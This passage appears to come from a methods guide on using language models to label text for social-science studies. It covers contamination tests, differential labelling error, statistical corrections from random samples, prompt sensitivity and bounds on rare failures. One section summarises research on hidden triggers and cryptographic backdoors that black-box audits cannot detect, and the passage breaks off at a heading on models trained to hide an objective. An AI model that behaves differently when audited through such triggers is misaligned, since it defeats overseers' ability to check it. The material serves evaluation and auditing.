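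The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the training data, so the objection from Das and colleagues applies. Lau and colleagues tested for it. A classifier given only the texts could partly separate the two groups, but detected none of the seen datasets at a 5% false-alarm rate. They also trained models further on randomly chosen datasets, so that date and style could not explain the result, and the test still detected 68% of them at the same rate. They then took two datasets that a text classifier could separate perfectly. The test scored them about equally when a model had trained on both or neither. When a model had trained on only one, that dataset scored higher, whichever of the two it was. This is good evidence that the score responds to training and not just to style.

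The test may not work on commercial models. It needs "prefill", which lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply so that the model continues the text instead of answering it. Some providers have withdrawn it from newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefill but still answered as assistants about 93% of the time when given no extracts. Opus got the maximum score on one set of mathematics problems because of three changed predictions in a single document. With two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, texts that had probably been in the training data scored close to texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues consider the Claude results unreliable and the commercial audits in general exploratory.

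### How much a positive or negative result shows

A positive result can be strong evidence. A model that reproduces three unusual sentences from the coders' notes has almost certainly seen them somewhere. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because tests often miss material the model has seen. In the trials by Lau and colleagues, a completion probe detected only 51 of 129 datasets known to be in the training data.

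The team should also interpret a negative result in light of what it believed before the test. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the 2021 codings were in the training data, which is odds of 9 to 1. The test from *Uncovering the Tells* misses about 10% of seen datasets and correctly identifies 95% of unseen ones. A negative result would multiply the odds by 0.10/0.95, lowering the probability to about 49%. After a negative completion probe, the probability would still be about 85%. Both calculations assume that the error rates from small open models apply to the closed one, which nobody has established.

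### Designs that avoid the question

The speech team's best option is to make new reference labels. Trained readers can label a random 500 of the 100,000 speeches and keep the labels off the internet and out of any prompt. The model may have memorized published codings for some speeches, but a random sample will contain about the same share of those speeches as the full set, so the agreement rate in the sample still estimates the rate for all 100,000. If three readers spend five minutes on each speech, the labeling takes 125 hours. Once the team publishes the labels, a later test of another model may need a new set.

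For simulated respondents, researchers can record the model's predictions before the human results exist. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses preregistered prospective validation and cites a benchmark for predicting the results of a very large study before their release. Researchers who do this still have to pay for and wait for the human study that the simulation might have replaced.

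Altering known items takes less work, but it may change more than their familiarity. The Llama models in Bose's study had error rates of up to 10% on the symbol task even without group pressure, so the two versions were not equally hard. Bose also tested anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number just seen. In gpt-oss-120B, anchoring was absent for real quantities and almost total for invented ones. This does not show that memorized answers had masked a bias, because for invented quantities the model had only the anchor to go on. Altering items also cannot rule out that the model knows an experiment's general pattern. When the experiment was named, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger framing effect (a shift in choices when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses) on an invented scenario than on the textbook one.

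The team could also choose a model with published training data, such as Pythia, OLMo or SmolLM, and search the data for the 2021 codings. It would have fewer models to choose from and would need to check that one of them labels speeches well enough. An exact search could miss a paraphrase, such as a blog post describing how the coders judged particular speeches.

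## Whether the outputs measure what the study needs

Even if a closed model stays the same throughout a study and has never seen the test material, its labels can be wrong for the study's purpose. A measurement is valid if it captures the concept the researchers mean to study well enough to support their conclusion. The speech team wants to compare how hostile two parties are, so most of the labels must be right, and the errors must not count against one party more than the other.

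### A false gap at 90% accuracy

Suppose each party gave 50,000 of the speeches, and 20% of each party's speeches are truly hostile. The model finds 90% of each party's hostile speeches. But it wrongly flags 5% of party A's non-hostile speeches and 15% of party B's, perhaps because party B talks more about crime and war.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile speeches | 10,000 | 10,000 |
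| Hostile speeches the model finds | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Other speeches it wrongly flags | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| All speeches labelled hostile | 11,000 (22%) | 15,000 (30%) |
| Correct labels | 47,000 (94%) | 43,000 (86%) |

Although the labels are 90% accurate overall, the team would report an eight-point gap that does not exist. The large dataset would also make the result look more certain than it is. If the team treated the labels as correct, its 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 7.5 to 8.5 points.

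This is differential error, meaning that the error rate varies with a variable the study analyses, in this case the party. Equal error rates do less damage. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of each party's non-hostile speeches, it would label 26% of each party's speeches hostile. Both figures would be too high, but the parties would correctly appear equally hostile. If the parties did differ, the measured gap would be a fifth smaller than the true gap, because it equals the true gap multiplied by 0.90 − 0.10.

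*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated drug study of 10,000 patients, in which an AI system reads medical notes and records side effects. The drug's true effect is to multiply the odds of a side effect by 2.7. With a system that is 93.6% accurate, but whose errors are mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, the study estimates 1.4. With one that is 93.8% accurate, but whose errors are mostly missed side effects in the other patients, it estimates 4.2. A system that gets 15% of the labels wrong at random is less accurate than either, but leads to an estimate of about 1.9, the closest of the three to the true value.

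### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

A benchmark score is an average over questions the researcher didn't write, and two models can get the same score while making different mistakes. Yang and Wang compared models' answers to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Any two of the models with over 60% accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

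They then had eight models redo the human labelling in two published studies. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, whose essays trained raters had scored. The programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with the raters' scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' (0.73) did not give the estimate closest to the original.

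The second study had found that Russian state television mentioned Russian officials more in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this finding, but two of the eight, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowdworkers, who can make mistakes, so the models were not necessarily wrong every time they differed from the labels. But the models can't all have been right, and a researcher who used only one would not have seen the conflict.

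*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes how particular model biases could distort findings in different fields. A lenient model makes an online community look safer than it is, and a model that prefers neutral labels makes public opinion look less polarized than it is. A team that changes models halfway through a study may therefore reach the opposite conclusion even if the rest of its analysis stays the same.

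### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such errors are. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as judging whether sentences in British party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, given five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and counted the model's result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion.

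The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.3% of the time. GPT-4o's overall error rate is therefore (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. For the smallest models, the overall rate was about 50%.

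Better models lowered the error rate, but with diminishing returns. In the Llama family, the error rate fell from 50.3% at 1 billion parameters to 36.6% at 8 billion, but only to 31.6% at 70 billion. Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. Some models reached an F1 score of 0.93 on one task and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable. Agreement among the human labellers did not predict which tasks were less prone to error.

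The tests on human labels are subject to chance, so a "wrong" conclusion is strictly one that differs from another estimate. The rate of wrong conclusions varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some judgements of ideology. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. The speech team can't take 31% as its own risk or assume that a strong model removes the risk.

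### What published studies check

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025, and found 27 in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which involved labelling or coding data. The group is small, but it includes every paper in those journals that met the criteria, and later researchers are likely to copy these papers.

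The papers reported no validation for eight of the 50 tasks. For another 28, they reported only one kind, usually a comparison with other labels for the same concept. Desai and colleagues list six kinds of evidence, which the speech team could apply as follows.

| Kind of validity | Check in the speech study |
|---|---|
| Face | Is the share of hostile speeches plausible? |
| Convergent | Do the labels agree with those of trained readers? |
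| Content | Does the model recognise sarcasm and formal insults as well as open abuse? |
| Discriminant | Does it confuse hostility with sad or violent subject matter? |
| Predictive | Do speeches labelled hostile draw more calls to order from the chair? |
| Hypothesis | Does hostility rise before elections, if theory says it should? |

In the example, the discriminant check would be the most useful because it could reveal why the model flags so many of party B's speeches. The team could pick speeches about crime that attack no one and count how many the model labels hostile.

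The comparisons with other labels were often weak. In one case, the human labels covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another computer method. When that method was an off-the-shelf tool, they mostly had not checked that it worked on their data. Some papers reported plain percentage agreement, which can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other.

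Many researchers also did not define what they were measuring. For 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues warn that leaving a concept undefined leaves its meaning up to the model. They also cite work by Halterman and Keith in which detailed definitions sometimes made models perform worse, so a longer prompt is not certain to help. The team needs a precise definition mainly so that readers can judge whether the model's labels fit it.

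### Correcting the result with a random sample

The team does not have to find a model without bias. It can measure the bias on a random sample and subtract it. Let *m* be the model's label for a speech (1 for hostile, 0 for not) and *y* the readers' label. The model labels all *N* of a party's speeches, and the readers label a random *n* of them. The corrected share of hostile speeches is

(average of *m* over all *N* speeches) + (average of *y* − *m* over the *n* speeches in the sample).

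Because the sample is random, the second average is an unbiased estimate of the average of *y* − *m* over all the party's speeches. Adding the average of *m* cancels the model's labels and leaves the average of *y*, the share the readers would have found if they had read every speech.

Suppose the readers label 500 speeches from each party. In a typical sample from party B, the model misses 10 hostile speeches and wrongly flags 60 others. The average difference is (10 − 60) / 500 = −0.10, and the corrected share is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. For party A, the model misses 10 and wrongly flags 20, so the corrected share is also 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20, which removes the false gap between the parties.

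Real samples vary around these numbers. For party B, *y* − *m* is +1 for 2% of speeches, −1 for 12% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.02 + 0.12 − 0.10² = 0.13, so the standard error is √(0.13 / 500), or about 0.016. With only the readers' labels, the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500), or about 0.018. Adding the model's labels for party B's 50,000 speeches therefore reduces the standard error about as much as having people read 115 more speeches. The gain is much larger for party A, where the model makes fewer mistakes and the standard error falls to 0.011.

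*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains this method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, and warns that it does not always improve on human labels alone. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of party B's other speeches, the method would lose this advantage. Later versions avoid the problem by giving the model's labels less weight when they are poor. The best weight for party B would be about 0.57, which would give a standard error of 0.0135.

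Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, for regressions. It replaces each label with

*g* + (*R* / π) × (*y* − *g*),

where *g* is a prediction of the readers' label, *R* is 1 if the readers labelled the speech and 0 if not, and π is the speech's chance of being in the sample. In the simplest case, *g* is just the model's label. With 500 of 50,000 speeches sampled, π is 0.01, so each difference counts 100 times. A speech that the model wrongly flagged gets the odd value of 1 − 100 = −99, but the average over all speeches is exactly the corrected share above. The team can then use these values in a regression that also includes, say, the year and the topic.

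Some speeches can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the team knows each speech's chance. The readers could label 250 of party B's speeches that the model called hostile and 250 that it did not, without knowing which were which. They would then spend more of their effort on the kind of speech the model most often gets wrong, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.012.

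The model can be arbitrarily biased, but the correction does depend on other conditions:

- The team must choose the sample at random, and every speech must have a known chance of selection above zero. If the readers took only short speeches, their corrections might not fit the long ones.
- The team must not use the same speeches to develop the prompt. Song and colleagues found that intervals became too narrow when researchers used the same data to train a model and to correct it. The team needs a separate pilot sample for trying out prompts.
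- Every speech needs a model label. Desai and colleagues found a study that discarded texts a content filter had blocked. The team could instead count every refusal as "not hostile" and let the correction remove the resulting error.
- The readers' labels must express what the study means by hostility.

The correction works as well for a closed model as for an open one, because none of these conditions concerns the model's weights or training data. It uses only the two sets of labels, and its guarantee comes from the random draw. The guarantee therefore covers only the speeches the team sampled from and the system that labelled them. If the team added speeches from another country's parliament, or the provider changed the model after the sample was complete, the old correction might not fit the new labels.

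*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists the Python package ppi_py for prediction-powered inference and the R package dsl for the method of Egami and colleagues. The team should save any probabilities the API returns, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using full probabilities rather than a single label can affect how precise the corrected result is.

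### How much precision the correction costs

After correction, the 95% interval for the gap between the parties runs from about −4 to +4 points. This is wider than the uncorrected interval around eight points, but that interval was wrong. Egami and colleagues simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate, and without correction the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

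Baumann and colleagues got less favorable results when they tested such corrections on their own tasks. The corrections reduced false discoveries, and one version brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences, by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. On average, researchers with 1,000 human labels did best using only those labels, and about 20% of their conclusions were still wrong.

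Analyses using uncorrected labels detect real differences easily partly because they also report differences that don't exist. It is better to compare the corrected analysis with one that uses human labels alone. The benefit of the corrected analysis then depends on how good the model is. Suppose party B's true rate were 25% and party A's 20%, with the same model errors as before. With 500 human labels per party, the corrected analysis would detect the gap about 73% of the time, against 48% for the human labels alone. A worse model could reduce the 73% to 48%. The team can estimate the benefit from its pilot sample before it pays for the full job.

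*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5–10% of the texts, which for the speech team would mean 5,000 to 10,000 speeches. But precision depends almost entirely on how many speeches the experts label rather than on their share of the total, so the team should work out the number from the smallest gap it wants to detect.

The calculation changes if hostility is the explanatory variable rather than the outcome. Suppose newspapers report 50% of party B's hostile speeches and 40% of its others, and the model's errors are unrelated to the coverage. Only 60% of the speeches labelled hostile are hostile, as are 3% of the rest, so the measured difference in coverage would be about 5.7 points instead of 10. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs no new data. Researchers create several measures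 from separate parts of the original data and use some of them as instrumental variables, which help to separate the concept from the error in any one measure. The approach is less promising if one closed model supplies every measure and makes the same mistake each time. The dsl package can also correct explanatory variables, but this again requires human labels.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Baumann and colleagues also looked at what happens when researchers choose a model and prompt to get the result they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. A reader who saw only the chosen combination could not know about the others.

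Yet the same study found that prompt design contributed less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. The two findings are compatible because the 1% covers only whether prompts contained examples and how detailed they were, not their exact wording, and because the whole statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation. So adding examples or detail will not reliably prevent wrong conclusions, but a small change of wording can still alter a result.

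Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary confidence intervals ignore this variation, and that the problem gets worse with more data. Labelling a million speeches would shrink the interval around eight points further without moving it towards zero.

The team can measure prompt sensitivity with repeated requests. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) compare the answers to a prompt with the answers to altered versions of it. Their main measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer probabilities under the two prompts. With only two possible labels, this is the change in the share of answers labelled "hostile". They acknowledge that nobody can verify whether calls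 to a closed model are independent.

The team could use the same method to look for political bias, by sending the model a speech with party A's name attached and then the same speech with party B's. If the name alone changed the label, the team would have found one cause of differential error and could remove party names from the prompt. A negative result would not rule out differential error, because the labels could still depend on party B's topics or style.

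The correction makes the choice of prompt much less likely to distort the results. Two prompts may give party B 30% and 26%, but after correction both estimates should be close to 20%, and the better prompt will only give a narrower interval. This assumes the team chooses a prompt before seeing the corrected results. If it corrected the labels from twenty prompts and reported the largest gap, it would be exploiting chance again.

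### When several models agree

If a team has no human labels and relies on the majority answer of three models, its error rate depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose each model wrongly flags 15% of party B's other speeches. The majority would wrongly flag about 6% of them if the mistakes were independent, but 15% if all three models made the same mistakes.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer. More accurate models did this more often. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that every model answered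 incorrectly. On one of them, all 37 chose the same one of the nine wrong answers.

These results come from exam questions, and errors in judging hostility may overlap more or less. But models that have learned from similar text could easily share a tendency to judge talk of crime as hostile. Combining them would then remove some random variation but leave the bias against party B, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* predicts when errors are systematically correlated.

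Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models label a speech differently, at least one is wrong. The team could rerun its analysis with several models, as Yang and Wang recommend, and treat a gap that appears with only some of them as unproven. Even if the gap appears with all of them, the team would still need human labels to confirm it.

### Auditing a group difference with few queries

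Outside auditors often want to know whether a commercial system treats two groups differently, but each query costs money. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing them carefully. They measure the difference between two groups in AUC, the probability that a system gives a random positive case (a toxic comment, say) a higher score than a random negative one. Their method has four steps:

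1. The auditor queries the system on a small starting sample.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the scores seen so far. One makes the difference between the groups as large as those scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow.
3. The auditor queries the system on the texts where the two imitations disagree most.
4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two imitations give nearly the same difference.

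Estimating the difference to within 0.02 this way took an average of 144 queries for a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, compared with 5,956 using a stratified random sample. For GPT-4.1-mini matching biographies to occupations, it took 340 queries instead of 1,748.

The method would not help the speech team much. It assumes that the auditor already has correct labels for all the texts, and these are the team's main expense. The number of queries is a minor concern because the team will send every speech to the model anyway. The selected texts are also not a random sample with known selection probabilities, so the team could not use them for the correction. Finally, AUC compares speeches within each party. If the model gave all of party B's speeches somewhat higher scores, their order and the AUC would stay the same, but more of them would score above the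 threshold for "hostile".

A plain random sample is enough to detect the difference in error rates. Among 500 speeches from each party, about 400 per party would not be hostile, and the model would wrongly flag about 20 of these from party A and 60 from party B. If the true error rates were equal, a difference that large would occur by chance in far fewer than one in 10,000 samples.

### Errors with no visible sign

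If the readers check only the labels that look doubtful, they may miss errors that look like correct answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested whether wrong answers look different from right ones in the small language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell right from wrong using 15 features that a user could see, including the answer's length, hedging words and stated confidence. It scored an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged almost 99 out of 100 whether or not the answer was right.

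Asking the same question five times worked better. Wrong answers varied more than right ones, and this variation separated the two with an AUC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematics problems. Withholding answers that varied cut confident answers to questions with false premises from 75% to 3%. The results apply to one model with about 3 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may give more useful signals. Repeating questions also multiplies the cost of running the model and misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

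A one-word label gives the speech team even fewer clues to an error than a short answer would. A random sample catches unremarkable mistakes in proportion to how common they are, but it may miss very rare ones. If the team dropped speeches with unstable labels, it would lose the borderline cases, which may be more common in one party. The team would do better to keep all the speeches and use the readers' sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

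### Simulated respondents

Simulated survey respondents have to be checked against real people's answers instead of readers' labels. Desai and colleagues examined two papers that relied on such simulations. One, by Bisbee and colleagues, found that the simulated answers overstated how strongly people felt for and against political parties. Argyle and colleagues note that training a model to be helpful and harmless also tends to make its output less varied, so a simulated public may be too uniform even when its average opinion is right.

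Researchers can still apply the correction if they survey a random sample of real people. They simulate the answers of everyone in the sample and of many more people from the same population, then use the differences between the real and simulated answers in the sample to adjust the simulated average. How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between the real and simulated answers of the same person. With the best weighting and a very large number of simulated respondents, the variance is 1 − *r*² times that of the human survey alone. If *r* is 0.3, the same precision takes 9% fewer interviews. If it were about 0.65, like the correlation between the model's and the readers' labels for party B's speeches, it would take 43% fewer.

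The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is for the average effects of whole experiments, not individual answers. A model may predict well which of two messages persuades more people and still be poor at predicting what a particular person will answer. Desai and colleagues also cite work suggesting that correcting model predictions with real answers tends to bring small gains. Researchers cannot make this correction when they have no real answers, for instance because the people are dead or cannot be reached.

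### Interpretive coding

People can label interpretive concepts, but they disagree about the labels. Two of the datasets that Baumann and colleagues used contain human judgements of politeness, which is close to the speech team's subject. Agreement was only 0.26 in one and 0.38 in the other, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, ask whether models that label text follow the researcher's definition or their own. Human coders may also depart from the definition, but researchers can ask them why. Desai and colleagues argue that a model's interpretation of a vague concept, such as hostility, does not represent any identifiable tradition or group of people.

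*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to labels that people dispute. In the speech study, two readers would label all the sampled speeches, and a panel of experts would decide the labels for a random subset. The panel could review a larger share of the speeches the readers disagreed on, but it would also have to review some they agreed on. The panel's decisions would correct the readers' labels, and the corrected labels would then correct the model's. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert decisions, provided the readers' labels were informative.

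Chew and Williams caution that the result estimates the labels the panel would assign if it judged every text, which may not reflect how hostile the texts actually are. If the panel judged party B more harshly, the corrected figures would include all of that bias. The team can reduce this risk by choosing experts with different political views and hiding the speaker's party where the text allows it.

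The readers should not see the model's label before they decide. In an experiment with 350 crowdworkers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them. They worked no faster but felt more confident, and the model scored better when evaluated against the resulting labels. If the speech team's readers also adopted the model's labels, they would copy some of its errors against party B, and the correction would not remove those errors.

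Sometimes readers disagree about the concept itself. One may count a sarcastic compliment as hostile and another may not, and both can defend their view. If party B uses more sarcasm, it will be more hostile under the first definition but perhaps not under the second. A larger sample would make the estimated gap between the parties more precise under each definition, but it wouldn't show which definition is right. The team could report both results, or study something narrower that its readers can agree on, such as direct insults to a named member.

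## What clean test results say about rare or hidden failures

The readers' random sample lets the speech team estimate the model's average error and correct for it. But a failure may be too rare to appear in the sample, or may occur only under conditions the test didn't include. Suppose the readers check 300 random speeches for labels that nobody could defend, such as "hostile" for a tribute to a dead colleague, and find none. There could still be about 1,000 such labels among the 100,000 speeches.

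### The rule of three

If a share *r* of all labels are gross errors, the chance that *n* random speeches contain none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. For 300 speeches, it gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant had.

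The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the clean sample, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. In drug safety, treating the bound as a frequency can make side effects that no one reported in a trial look more common than they are.

To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 100 gross errors among the 100,000 labels, the team would need to check about 3,000 speeches and find no gross errors. If three readers each spent five minutes on every speech, this would take 750 hours in total. A single gross error among 300 speeches would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

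The calculation assumes that the checked speeches are a random sample of the study's data and that the same system labelled the rest. The team can meet both conditions by drawing the random sample after all the speeches have been labelled. The formula also assumes independent draws, but the team never picks the same speech twice. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on counting rare items in large document collections, points out that sampling without repeats makes a sample with none of the rare items slightly less likely, so the bound is a little too cautious.

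The readers also have to notice the errors, and they will miss any that they also make themselves. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the speech team's readers spot only 80% of gross errors, the bound rises to 1.25%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a complete failure in a small group. Suppose 400 of the speeches are in a minority language and the model gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 300 would have a 30% chance of including none of them. The team would do better to check this group separately. If 60 speeches from it showed no errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be about 5%.

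The 95% confidence also applies to only one type of failure at a time. A sample of 300 speeches has about a 5% chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of speeches, so it would miss one in 20 such failures on average. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with bounds that hold for all unseen categories at once. In a simple version for a list of 20 failures, ln(20/0.05), or about 6, replaces the 3. The team could then say with 95% confidence that none of the listed failures that didn't appear in the sample affects more than 2% of speeches, even if others on the list did appear.

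### When the test differs from the study

Clean results mean much less if the failure is rarer in the test than in the study. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models that behave well except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers can exist without anyone planting them, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that has hardly ever been tested in snow and is then sold to someone who drives almost entirely in snow.

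Let ε be the probability that a random test input is a trigger, and δ the probability that an input in actual use is one. The number of tests needed to find a trigger follows in three steps:

1. One random test input misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, and *m* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−*m*ε).
2. To find a trigger with probability 1 − η, the tester makes the chance of missing equal to η, so e^(−*m*ε) = η.
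3. Solving for *m* gives *m* = ln(1/η)/ε.

Srivastava calculates that if a trigger occurs in one test input in 1,000, a tester needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of detecting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The 95% figure is the rule of three in reverse, about three divided by the trigger's frequency in the test inputs. The tester needs just as many queries even if the failure is common in actual use.

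With too few queries, any estimate of the error rate in use can be badly wrong. Suppose the speech team tests the model on 300 recent speeches, but 30% of its full collection is older speeches scanned from paper and full of misread letters. Only one recent speech in 2,000 has text like this, so the test will probably include none. Two models could give identical answers on clean text, yet one could be just as accurate on scanned text while the other's error rate there is 50 percentage points higher. Over the full collection, their error rates would differ by 0.3 × 50 = 15 points.

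There is an 86% chance that the 300 test speeches include no scanned text. In that case both models give the same answers, so the team would report the same error rate for both, and the figure would be at least 7.5 points off for one of them. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for at least one of two such models is no less than

(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where *L* is the difference in error rate between triggers and other inputs. In the example this is about 3.2 points. Better statistics cannot help, because the test results contain no information about how the model handles scanned text.

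The speech team can avoid the problem by sampling from all 100,000 speeches, since about 90 of the 300 would then be scanned. Researchers who rely on a published benchmark, or who plan to give an agent tasks they cannot foresee, do not have this option.

### Choosing the questions cleverly

Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, an auditor who follows up suspicious answers does no better than one who tests at random. The proof uses a hash function, which assigns every possible input a number that looks random, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below ε. Until the auditor hits a trigger, earlier answers don't help locate the triggers. Every new question therefore has the same chance ε of finding one, and *m* questions have a chance of at most *m*ε. With one trigger in 2,000 inputs, 300 questions would succeed at most 15% of the time, however the auditor chose them.

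Triggers scattered like this also do little damage, because on average they are as rare in use as in testing. In this case, Srivastava can guarantee an error of (ε*L* / 4)(1 − *m*ε), which for these numbers is at most about 0.01 percentage points. Such triggers can be rare in testing and common in use only if someone who knows where they are puts them into the real inputs.

Srivastava's last impossibility result describes how this could happen, using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if the function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the key can work out a matching second part for any first part, and so can make any real input a trigger. An auditor without the key can only guess, and if each part has *n* bits, each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of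 success, so no feasible number of queries would be enough.

This result assumes that such functions exist, a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the auditor cannot compute the function, since otherwise the auditor could pick any second part and calculate the matching first part.

Srivastava states that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. In the speech study, the provider would have to build the secret check into the model, and members of parliament would have to include matching codes in their speeches. The provider could instead add the codes itself after receiving each request, but it would need to know which requests were part of the audit so that it could leave the codes out of them.

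Ordinary failures usually cluster in certain kinds of input, such as scanned text, sarcasm or long quotations. Someone who has seen one example can look for more, so a targeted search often finds problems faster than random sampling. The team can use both methods, but only the random sample supports the 3/*n* bound.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

Experiments give some idea of how well auditors find less extreme flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, published in November, used public data from a large trial of stroke treatments. They trained eight models to predict either death or death or dependency within six months, from 25 inputs such as age and blood pressure. They then made three flawed copies of each model:

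- One underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, dividing their odds by about 2.7.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- One had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. Its only tool was a calculator that could also return the audited model's predictions for invented patients. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

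The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence is effectively 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals and concerned visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors.

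The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the check, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failed reports described something that was present in the model but small. In 15% of the 1,089 cases, the program could not find the reported problem at all. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and on average it listed more problems for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). The order of the list was more useful than its length, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

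We can learn little about rare failures from these results. Even the smallest subgroup contained 6% of the patients, so by Srivastava's formula a random sample of about 50 patients would have had a 95% chance of including someone from it. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that they did not test what the auditor would find without that help. The speech team could still use a language model in this way to suggest weaknesses, such as the labeller treating talk of crime as hostile, and then test each suggestion on speeches that people have read.

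### Models trained to hide an objective

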